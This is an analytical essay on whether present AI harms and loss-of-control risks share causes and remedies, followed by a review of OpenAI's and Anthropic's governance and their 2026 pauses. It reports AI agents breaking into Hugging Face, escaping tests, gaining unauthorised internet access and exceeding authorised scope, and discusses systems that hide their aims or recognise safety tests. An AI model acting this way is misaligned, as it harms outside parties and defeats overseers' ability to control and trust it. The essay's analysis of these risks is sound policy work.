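When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The break-in also showed, on a small scale, what can happen when nobody is watching AI agents. People who put present harms first and people who fear a machine takeover could both have cited it. According to the continuity claim, such overlaps are no coincidence. Present failures and future risks have causes, actors or remedies in common, and the failures may also develop into the risks.

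Two risks can be connected in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a landlord saves money on repairs, leaving his tenants with damp walls and old wiring. The damp makes them ill now, and the wiring may start a fire one day. Both risks have the same actor and cause, and an inspector could order him to deal with both. But a dehumidifier would help only with the damp, just as a smoke alarm would help only in a fire. If water from the walls gets into the wiring and starts a fire, the first risk has grown into the second, and drying the walls would have prevented both.

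A frontier AI developer might underpay the people who filter its models' output and also skip safety tests to beat a rival. Both problems would perhaps come from the same hurry, but paying the workers properly would still leave the tests undone.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find that critics of present harms and people who fear uncontrollable AI agree about many of the causes. Both groups worry about competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and both think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. One of their main disagreements is about how likely it is that anyone will build an agent that people cannot control.

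### Near-term and long-term

People often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. These are capabilities (whether a problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems), impacts (how far into the future the effects reach), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be).

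One of their examples is that today's algorithms could worsen inequality for a very long time. The table below applies this to lending software and compares it with a loss of control.

| | Lending software that keeps poor districts poor | Loss of control over a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Current | Much more advanced |
| **Impacts** | Begin now and could last for generations | Begin later and could be permanent |
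| **Certainty** | Regulators can count refused loans, but the lasting effects are harder to predict | Speculative |
| **Extremity** | Serious for millions of people, but not existential | Possibly extinction |

The lending software uses near-term technology but has long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases because neither label fits. They also mention that AI that needs large amounts of data is changing what people expect to keep private, a change that could outlast the programs that caused it.

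The labels can also make people misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the warnings didn't depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger at that point.

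We can use the four dimensions to sort problems, but not to work out whether solving one would help with another. For that, we need to know how a present harm might lead to a later catastrophe.

### How small harms could add up

Most writers on existential risk have imagined a sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this decisive risk with an accumulative one. On her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

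The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind are mostly familiar, such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and job losses. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his fears were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the problems Gebru worries about could together become existentially serious.

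For example, suppose a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a shock too large for it to withstand. Its chance of collapse over 20 years is about 2 per cent. Then false news destroys trust in official announcements, automation ruins the finances of local government, and hackers learn how the power grid works. If five setbacks like these, none catastrophic by itself, each double the yearly chance, that chance rises to 3.2 per cent, and the chance of collapse over the next 20 years rises to about 48 per cent.

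The example assumes that the damage lasts. But societies also repair themselves, and a bank that has survived one cyberattack may be better prepared for the next. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires that damage build up faster than people can repair it, and that the final collapse be permanent. Permanence is a demanding condition, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its population. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical threshold to other work, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to say how close to collapse we are.

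A more modest version of this claim is easier to accept. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect near-term problems to affect how vulnerable society is to later AI, for instance by making society more turbulent. If citizens no longer believed their government, their country would find it harder to respond to an out-of-control AI system, whatever had caused the system to escape.

This gives people who mainly fear extinction a reason to help someone who wants to deal with present harms, but only with the harms that make society fragile. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants may do them a serious injustice without making collapse any more likely. Someone who defends work on present harms only as a way to prevent extinction may have no argument for helping those applicants.

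### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another way for present problems to grow into an existential catastrophe. It needs no triggering event, and no AI system has to disobey anyone. In outline:

1. Large institutions such as markets and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's labour and thought.
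3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of their ability to steer institutions, and institutions lose much of their reason to serve people.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a failure in one of them can make the others worse.
6. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe.

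The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies grow and ship coffee because people will pay for it, and most people can pay for it because they earn wages. If software did the work, that money would go to the software's owners, and companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

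States also need workers who pay taxes, soldiers who fight and officials who carry out orders. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from something like oil. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them.

Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on profits. It could save $3 billion a year by neglecting its schools, but wages would eventually fall by 10 per cent, and it would lose $8 billion a year in tax. A government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. After automation, taxes on wages bring in $5 billion and taxes on profits $95 billion. Neglecting the schools would still save $3 billion, but the government would now lose only $0.5 billion in tax. If it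 cared only about money, it would now neglect the schools, even if its ministers were no more selfish than before.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after it had ruined its believers.

The fifth step is why people might fail to correct any of this. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits to it, which makes them richer and pays for more lobbying. If the state taxes the companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy coffee again, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on them for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because an economic problem has become a political one.

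Pueyo's thought experiment, in which firms without human owners outgrow all others, assumed that governments would do very little to stop them. One possible reason, based on the argument about disempowerment, is that governments might no longer need the people those firms were harming.

The outcome might look pleasant at first, because people could grow richer even as their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, much as rich newcomers can price residents out of a town.

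#### Reasons to doubt it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed they were losing influence and wanted to stop it, each company and country would still have its own reasons to automate. A country that kept human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that replaced them, and strong economic growth might hide the loss of influence. But a gradual process also leaves time to act. The many workers who lost their jobs would still have their votes for a while. The argument holds only if they lose their political power before they use it, which is possible but far from certain. People may also act before they lose their jobs, since most of the voters who wanted a pause in the recent American poll on pausing AI presumably still had theirs.

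Institutions may also restrain one another, as when states regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Checks can therefore fail, though governments did eventually restrict smoking.

Being useful isn't the only thing that protects people. Retired people no longer work or fight, but they receive pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live in societies that need their children's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so nobody has seen what institutions would do in that position. We therefore can't settle the matter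 from history, and it's hard to be confident about the second step.

If everyone owned shares in AI companies, they could live on the profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting in a strong position. But the landowners did not starve, so their history is much better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would die out.

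The third step also depends on AI that can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people can. Someone who thinks people will always be better at much of it can reject the argument at this step.

These objections make extinction look less likely, but a large loss of human influence remains plausible. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, taxing its profits, requiring human oversight and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

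### Working on institutions and AI together

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes working on both problems at once. The "stack" is the series of institutions through which information about people's wishes passes. For example, a woman joins a social network because she wants to feel close to her friends. The network's software records this as engagement, its managers see a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. By then, nobody can tell whether she enjoys being there or can't stop scrolling.

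The proposed solution is a better way to describe what people value. Economists often infer it from what people choose, but a choice may result from addiction or social pressure. AI developers often write down principles such as "be helpful", but that principle doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. *Full-Stack Alignment* recommends "thick models of value", which also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she values.

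In one example, a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some people first said it should tell her to follow the Bible. When they reflected on what mattered in such a decision, they mentioned things like giving her a chance to talk to a more experienced mentor. Participants then judged whether a person in that situation would become wiser by following one value rather than another. In a representative sample, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

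This is an encouraging result on a subject that bitterly divides Americans, but nobody lost money by taking part. It is much harder to get a company to act on such values when they conflict with its revenue. The intermediary that would pay suppliers for helping their customers flourish is meant to solve this problem by bargaining for thousands of customers at once. *Full-Stack Alignment* leaves open how the intermediary would get enough bargaining power, how it would measure flourishing if companies tried to manipulate the measurements, and who would bear the risk when results took years to appear. The paper describes thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical".

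It is also unclear whether values collected this way could reliably guide an AI agent's actions. If they couldn't, even a perfect description of what people care about would help little against a loss of control.

The proposal shares ideas with the two accounts of growing risk, including the comparison with rentier states, partly because some of the same people worked on them. Kasirzadeh and David Duvenaud both helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. So we should be careful not to count the three as independent support for the continuity claim.

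### Whether the same remedies would work

If present and future risks call for the same remedies, it matters much less which we put first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think that clearer liability, risk assessments by outsiders and a slower AI race would probably make both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse of AI less likely. The table instead addresses whether six remedies would help with both present harms and loss of control.

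| Remedy | Present harms | Loss of control | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Helps. Companies pay for more of the damage they do. | Helps to prevent accidents that a company could pay for, but does much less about larger ones. | Little conflict between the two. |
| Outside audits | Help if auditors check for bias, privacy and effects on users. | Help if auditors test for dangerous behaviour before release. | The two kinds of test compete for money and staff. |
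| Whistleblower protection | Helps. Staff can reveal harm that a company hides. | Helps if staff notice the danger in time. | Little conflict, unless leaks reveal how to get round safeguards. |
| Antitrust | Helps. Customers can leave, and companies have less political power. | May hurt. More rivals may race, and they may be unable to agree to slow down. | Help with one may come at the expense of the other. |
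| Limits on training | Do little about systems already in use. | Help by giving people more time. | May protect the largest companies from competitors. |
| Technical alignment research | Helps when a system fails its users, but not when it does what a harmful company wants. | Helps most directly. | Makes AI more useful to people who want to misuse it. |

Whistleblower protection is a clear example of a remedy for both present and future risks. A law that protected Frances Haugen when she revealed documents about teenagers could also protect an engineer who revealed that a company had ignored a failed safety test. Legislators could pass such a law without deciding which problem is more important.

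Outside audits differ more than they seem to. The auditor in Meta's settlement has to check things like whether the night-time block works, while the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to interpret the messages agents sent one another. Both need the legal right to look inside a company, which a single law could provide. But few people could do both jobs, so a government would still have to decide how many of each to hire.

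As Shavell described, a company can't pay for more harm than it is worth, which limits what liability can do. Even so, liability could make companies more careful about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, and the same precautions might also prevent something worse.

Limits on training AI models would not directly help someone whose application a biased program has already rejected. They might help her indirectly if they gave regulators time to catch up.

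#### Antitrust and slowing down

Antitrust law tries to prevent a few companies from dominating a market. Suppose each developer of very capable AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent with three developers and about 40 per cent with ten. Breaking up the largest companies would therefore increase this risk, unless the smaller ones were slower or more careful. But three companies would have far more power over their customers and over governments than ten would, so somebody who fears gradual disempowerment might prefer ten.

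Agreements between companies raise the same difficulty. If rivals agreed to train their models more slowly, they might all be safer, but antitrust law is supposed to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back production. A legislature could make an exception for safety agreements, though the companies might use it to keep out newcomers.

Open-weight models involve a similar trade-off. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, publishing a powerful model's weights lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to ensure they deploy it safely. It also lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

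### Control over AI and control over people

Better engineering can do harm in the wrong hands, as in the example of the dictator's surveillance system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that making powerful AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will take over, but may also help someone use it to seize power.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and engineers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method does not require the people to have good preferences. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model provides the feedback. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this variant could also make harmful systems easier to train.

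In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found he could retrain an open model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. A company can therefore align its model carefully and still be unable to control what other people do with a copy.

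We can write the trade-off as a formula, if we pretend that AI is either completely obedient or not obedient at all:

> overall risk = (1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*

Here *a* is the chance that powerful AI does what its operators want, *t* (for takeover) is the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and *m* (for misuse) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Better alignment reduces the overall risk only when disobedient AI is more dangerous than obedient AI. Suppose *t* is 50 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent. Research that raises *a* from 60 to 80 per cent then lowers the overall risk from 26 to 18 per cent. But if institutions are so bad that *m* is 60 per cent, the same research raises the overall risk slightly, from 56 to 58 per cent.

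Under the formula, better institutions also become more valuable as engineers succeed. When *a* is 80 per cent, cutting *m* from 60 to 10 per cent lowers the overall risk by 40 percentage points. When *a* is only 20 per cent, the same reform lowers it by 10. Someone optimistic about the engineering therefore has more reason to care who will control the result.

Obedience comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partly aligned system could be obedient enough to help with an attack but too unreliable to be safe. They distinguish static alignment, in which a system matches its operators' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it adapts as those goals change. Static alignment makes long-term misuse harder because the operators can't easily turn the system to new purposes, but it can leave them with a system that no longer does what they want.

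In principle, developers could avoid the trade-off by aligning a system with everyone's interests, not just its owner's. But the owner could still retrain it, so this solution works only if someone can prevent that.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same law without agreeing on which risk matters more. Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who disagree about principles still agree on what to do. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the disagreement is hard to resolve and there is an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example, because governments with very different ideas about where rights come from agreed on a list of them.

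Nobody seems close to proving how likely an AI takeover is, and legislatures are already writing laws. Bristow and colleagues mention an open letter calling for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. A researcher measuring racial bias in a chatbot and one testing whether it can design a virus could both sign that letter.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with three cases. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. During the Cold War, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few specific goals and stayed in touch with their Soviet counterparts, which helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public quarrel in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to get politicians interested in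 developing the technology responsibly.

Three cases are too few to establish that unity made the difference. The biologists agreed about their own experiments, which is easier than getting a trillion-dollar industry to change. But Stix and Maas are probably right that researchers who attack one another start to look like competing interest groups, which makes them easier for politicians to ignore.

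Such agreements are easiest when a law can stay general, as a whistleblower protection law can. They are harder when a law has to be specific. A law that requires audits has to list what auditors should test, and if there is money for only one kind of test, the two sides will have to argue about their reasons after all. Antitrust is harder still, because the two sides may want opposite things.

Bristow and colleagues report that, before cooperating, some people who work on present harms want those who warn about extinction to acknowledge that such warnings benefit technology companies, whether or not the warnings are true. This seems a small concession to make for an ally, and it does not require anyone to give up a belief about the risk.

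### When there is no second attempt

The main reason to treat loss of control as a separate problem is that people might not be able to learn from it. Societies usually allow new technology and then correct what goes wrong, which Nielsen thinks generally works well. After scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals causing it. Commercial flying became very safe partly because investigators could study each crash and airlines could change their practices before the next one.

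Suppose a safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of failing the first time anyone relies on it, and engineers can fix it after they see it fail. If it guards against bias in hiring software, a failure may mean a year of unfair rejections, followed by a correction and perhaps compensation. If it is the only safeguard against a system that could take permanent control, nobody would be able to fix it after a failure. The second safeguard therefore has to work the first time, even though the engineers, the company and its incentives could be the same in both cases.

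Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that institutions have far more influence over misuse and gradual takeover than over sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who has access to AI and who is watching them. As in the checkpoints argument, the chance to stop a sudden takeover comes mostly before anyone releases the system.

How far this separates the two risks depends on how sudden the change would be. Correcting problems as they arise is a good strategy if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Nielsen doubts that AI will always improve that slowly, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that a confident expert can fail to foresee a sudden advance, though it doesn't show that AI will make one.

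The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that people will get warnings. Agents escaped from tests while they were still weak enough for people to stop them, and developers have had a chance to improve their safeguards. If every dangerous ability appears first in a clumsy form, loss of control may be more like aviation than it seems. However, Stix and Maas note that researchers disagree about whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of those of later systems.

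A system that concealed its aims until it was strong enough to win would produce no small failures to learn from. A regulator who had spent ten years on hiring software would know how to demand a company's records and deal with its lawyers, but she would have had no practice at telling whether a system had passed its safety tests because it was safe or because it could recognise a test.

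## How AI companies' commitments to the public have held up

A regulator may be unable to tell a safe AI system from one that behaves safely only because it recognises its tests. The regulator has a similar problem with the company that built the system, which may behave well because it wants to serve the public or because doing so costs it little at the moment. The leading developers all say they want to benefit humanity, and some have adopted legal arrangements meant to hold them to that aim when it becomes expensive.

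### Who can enforce a promise

The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. AI developers have used four devices to commit themselves to something wider.

One way a company can commit itself to the public is to put itself under a nonprofit's control. A nonprofit has no owners who can demand its profits, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If the nonprofit controls a company, its directors can replace managers who neglect that purpose. If the directors neglect it too, members of the public usually can't sue. The state's attorney general can sue on their behalf, so enforcement depends on an elected official who has many other cases.

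OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter obliges directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

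Delaware's courts give directors a lot of room in striking this balance. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone who has lost her job to an AI system can't. The shareholders who sue need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent is $30 billion, so listing on a stock exchange makes such a suit far easier to bring. But the investor who brings it has to want the company to earn less, like the ethical shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model.

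The public benefit corporation form is better at protecting directors who want to give up profit than at forcing them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

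Anthropic also has a trust that elects directors. The trustees hold a special share that carries votes but no money, so they can act by voting, without going to court. Their influence is limited to the directors they can choose.

The fourth device is a published safety policy, in which a developer says what tests it will run and what results would make it hold back. Outsiders generally can't enforce such a policy as they would a contract. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, and lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. A developer can avoid violating its policy by changing it first, as long as it publishes the new version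 and its reasons for the change.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donors could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped investors' returns, and the cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

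On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors had voted to remove him, and no shareholder could overrule them. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman got his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

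The board had complete legal control of OpenAI, but most of the company's value was in employees who could leave. Any of the four devices would face the same problem. For instance, a trust that replaced Anthropic's directors would still need engineers willing to work for the new directors.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is less useful as a test of whether a nonprofit board will put safety before profit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The directors also explained very little at the time. If they had given the staff a specific reason, more of the directors might have stayed, so the board may have failed partly because it handled the dismissal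 badly.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Control of OpenAI was a valuable charitable asset, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if the nonprofit gave it away. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October.

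Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. The plan also removed the cap on investors' returns. In exchange, the attorneys general obtained several conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

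The first condition is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule, which requires directors to balance the public's interests against shareholders'. A public official also backs it. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the nonprofit's directors would often have been judging their own decisions.

Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024 to enforce the nonprofit's mission, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed it. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. Musk also owns a competing AI company, so he stood to gain from any delay to OpenAI. Few people have both the money and the legal standing to bring such a case, and those who do may have a personal interest in the outcome.

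### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and made it a public benefit corporation. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares on 26 October 2026, outsiders could examine how these arrangements would work in a listed company.

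Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so nobody has seen how a public benefit corporation performs under the pressures that a company of Anthropic's size will face.

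Ordinary investors own most of Anthropic's economic value but cannot outvote its founders on most matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that the founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can decide. The share keeps its power until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic.

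The trust's power is over the board, which has seven seats:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates someone, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

AP expects Anthropic's founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this job, but the company qualifies for an exemption because the trust can elect most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

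If the trustees conclude that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can't order the managers to stop. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace their three directors with three who will oppose the release. But if the founders' three directors support it, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that person without the committee's consent.

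The trust had more control before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust could then elect four of the seven directors by itself. But one of those four seats was vacant in early October 2026, and the chief executive could break a tie among the remaining six directors. The trustees therefore had the right to a majority but were not using it. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check what else the trustees may do.

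Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if they act together with employees. Employees receive special votes on such questions, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This could help the public if the trustees went wrong, but it also means that a popular chief executive might defeat the trustees much as Altman defeated his board, but by a vote.

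These arrangements protect Anthropic well from its investors but much less from its founders. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through special shares, and The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised policy issues at its annual meetings before it settled the cases about children's safety. Special shares that help a careful founder resist greedy shareholders can also let a careless founder ignore worried ones. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive, but they could still misjudge how dangerous a model is.

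The filing also gives Anthropic's directors more freedom to choose either caution or recklessness. In it, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose, so an investor who objects to caution will find it hard to claim he wasn't warned. Anthropic also tells investors, according to the Los Angeles Times, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," and outsiders who object to recklessness have no right to sue over that purpose.

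Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people surrounded by others who think they are helping humanity will ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. It is harder to measure than profit, because a company could describe almost any useful product as a benefit to humanity.

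Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He points out that its core business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it tells investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. However, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's investor filing cover risks, including the risk that models develop too quickly for adequate safeguards.

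### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

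A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, the less careful ones will keep going and soon have the most capable systems, so keeping the pledge might make everyone less safe. If Anthropic had come to believe this, it was better to say so openly than to leave a promise in its policy that it meant to break.

Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. A pledge to pause protects the public only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business most, which is when a rival is close behind. The new version excuses Anthropic from pausing in that situation. Outsiders who had relied on the old pledge could not hold the company to it, because the policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the trust.

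Nine months later, Anthropic showed some restraint by delaying the training of a new model, though no pledge required it to. It had earlier withdrawn a promise before the promise became binding. Someone who read only its published policy in February would probably not have predicted the delay.

### Google's motto and Google's promises

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Google has never had a public-benefit structure. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto had no legal force.

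Regulators could enforce Google's more specific promises to some extent, though they could not have fined it for breaking its motto, "Don't be evil". In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged Google with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy. A year later it accused Google of breaching the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid a civil penalty of $22.5 million, a record at the time. The company admitted no wrongdoing in either case. The fine amounted to about four hours of its revenue that year, so it was hardly a deterrent.

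A promise to benefit humanity is more like the motto than like a privacy promise. It is also much less specific than Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which at least described something outsiders could recognise.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence from Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

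### What developers held back in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up things that a company in a hurry would want.

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos, then its most capable model | Its own conclusion that the model was too dangerous for the public |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare models for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
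| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of cyberattack skills and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
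| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Dario Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pauses in the post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 30 November both companies made further announcements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, were to protect the model from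 theft and improve its alignment.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment. Dozens had already moved. Smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

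Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making its successors more capable. The delay is meant to give people time to examine the model before it influences the next one. Work on safety and security can go ahead during the wait.

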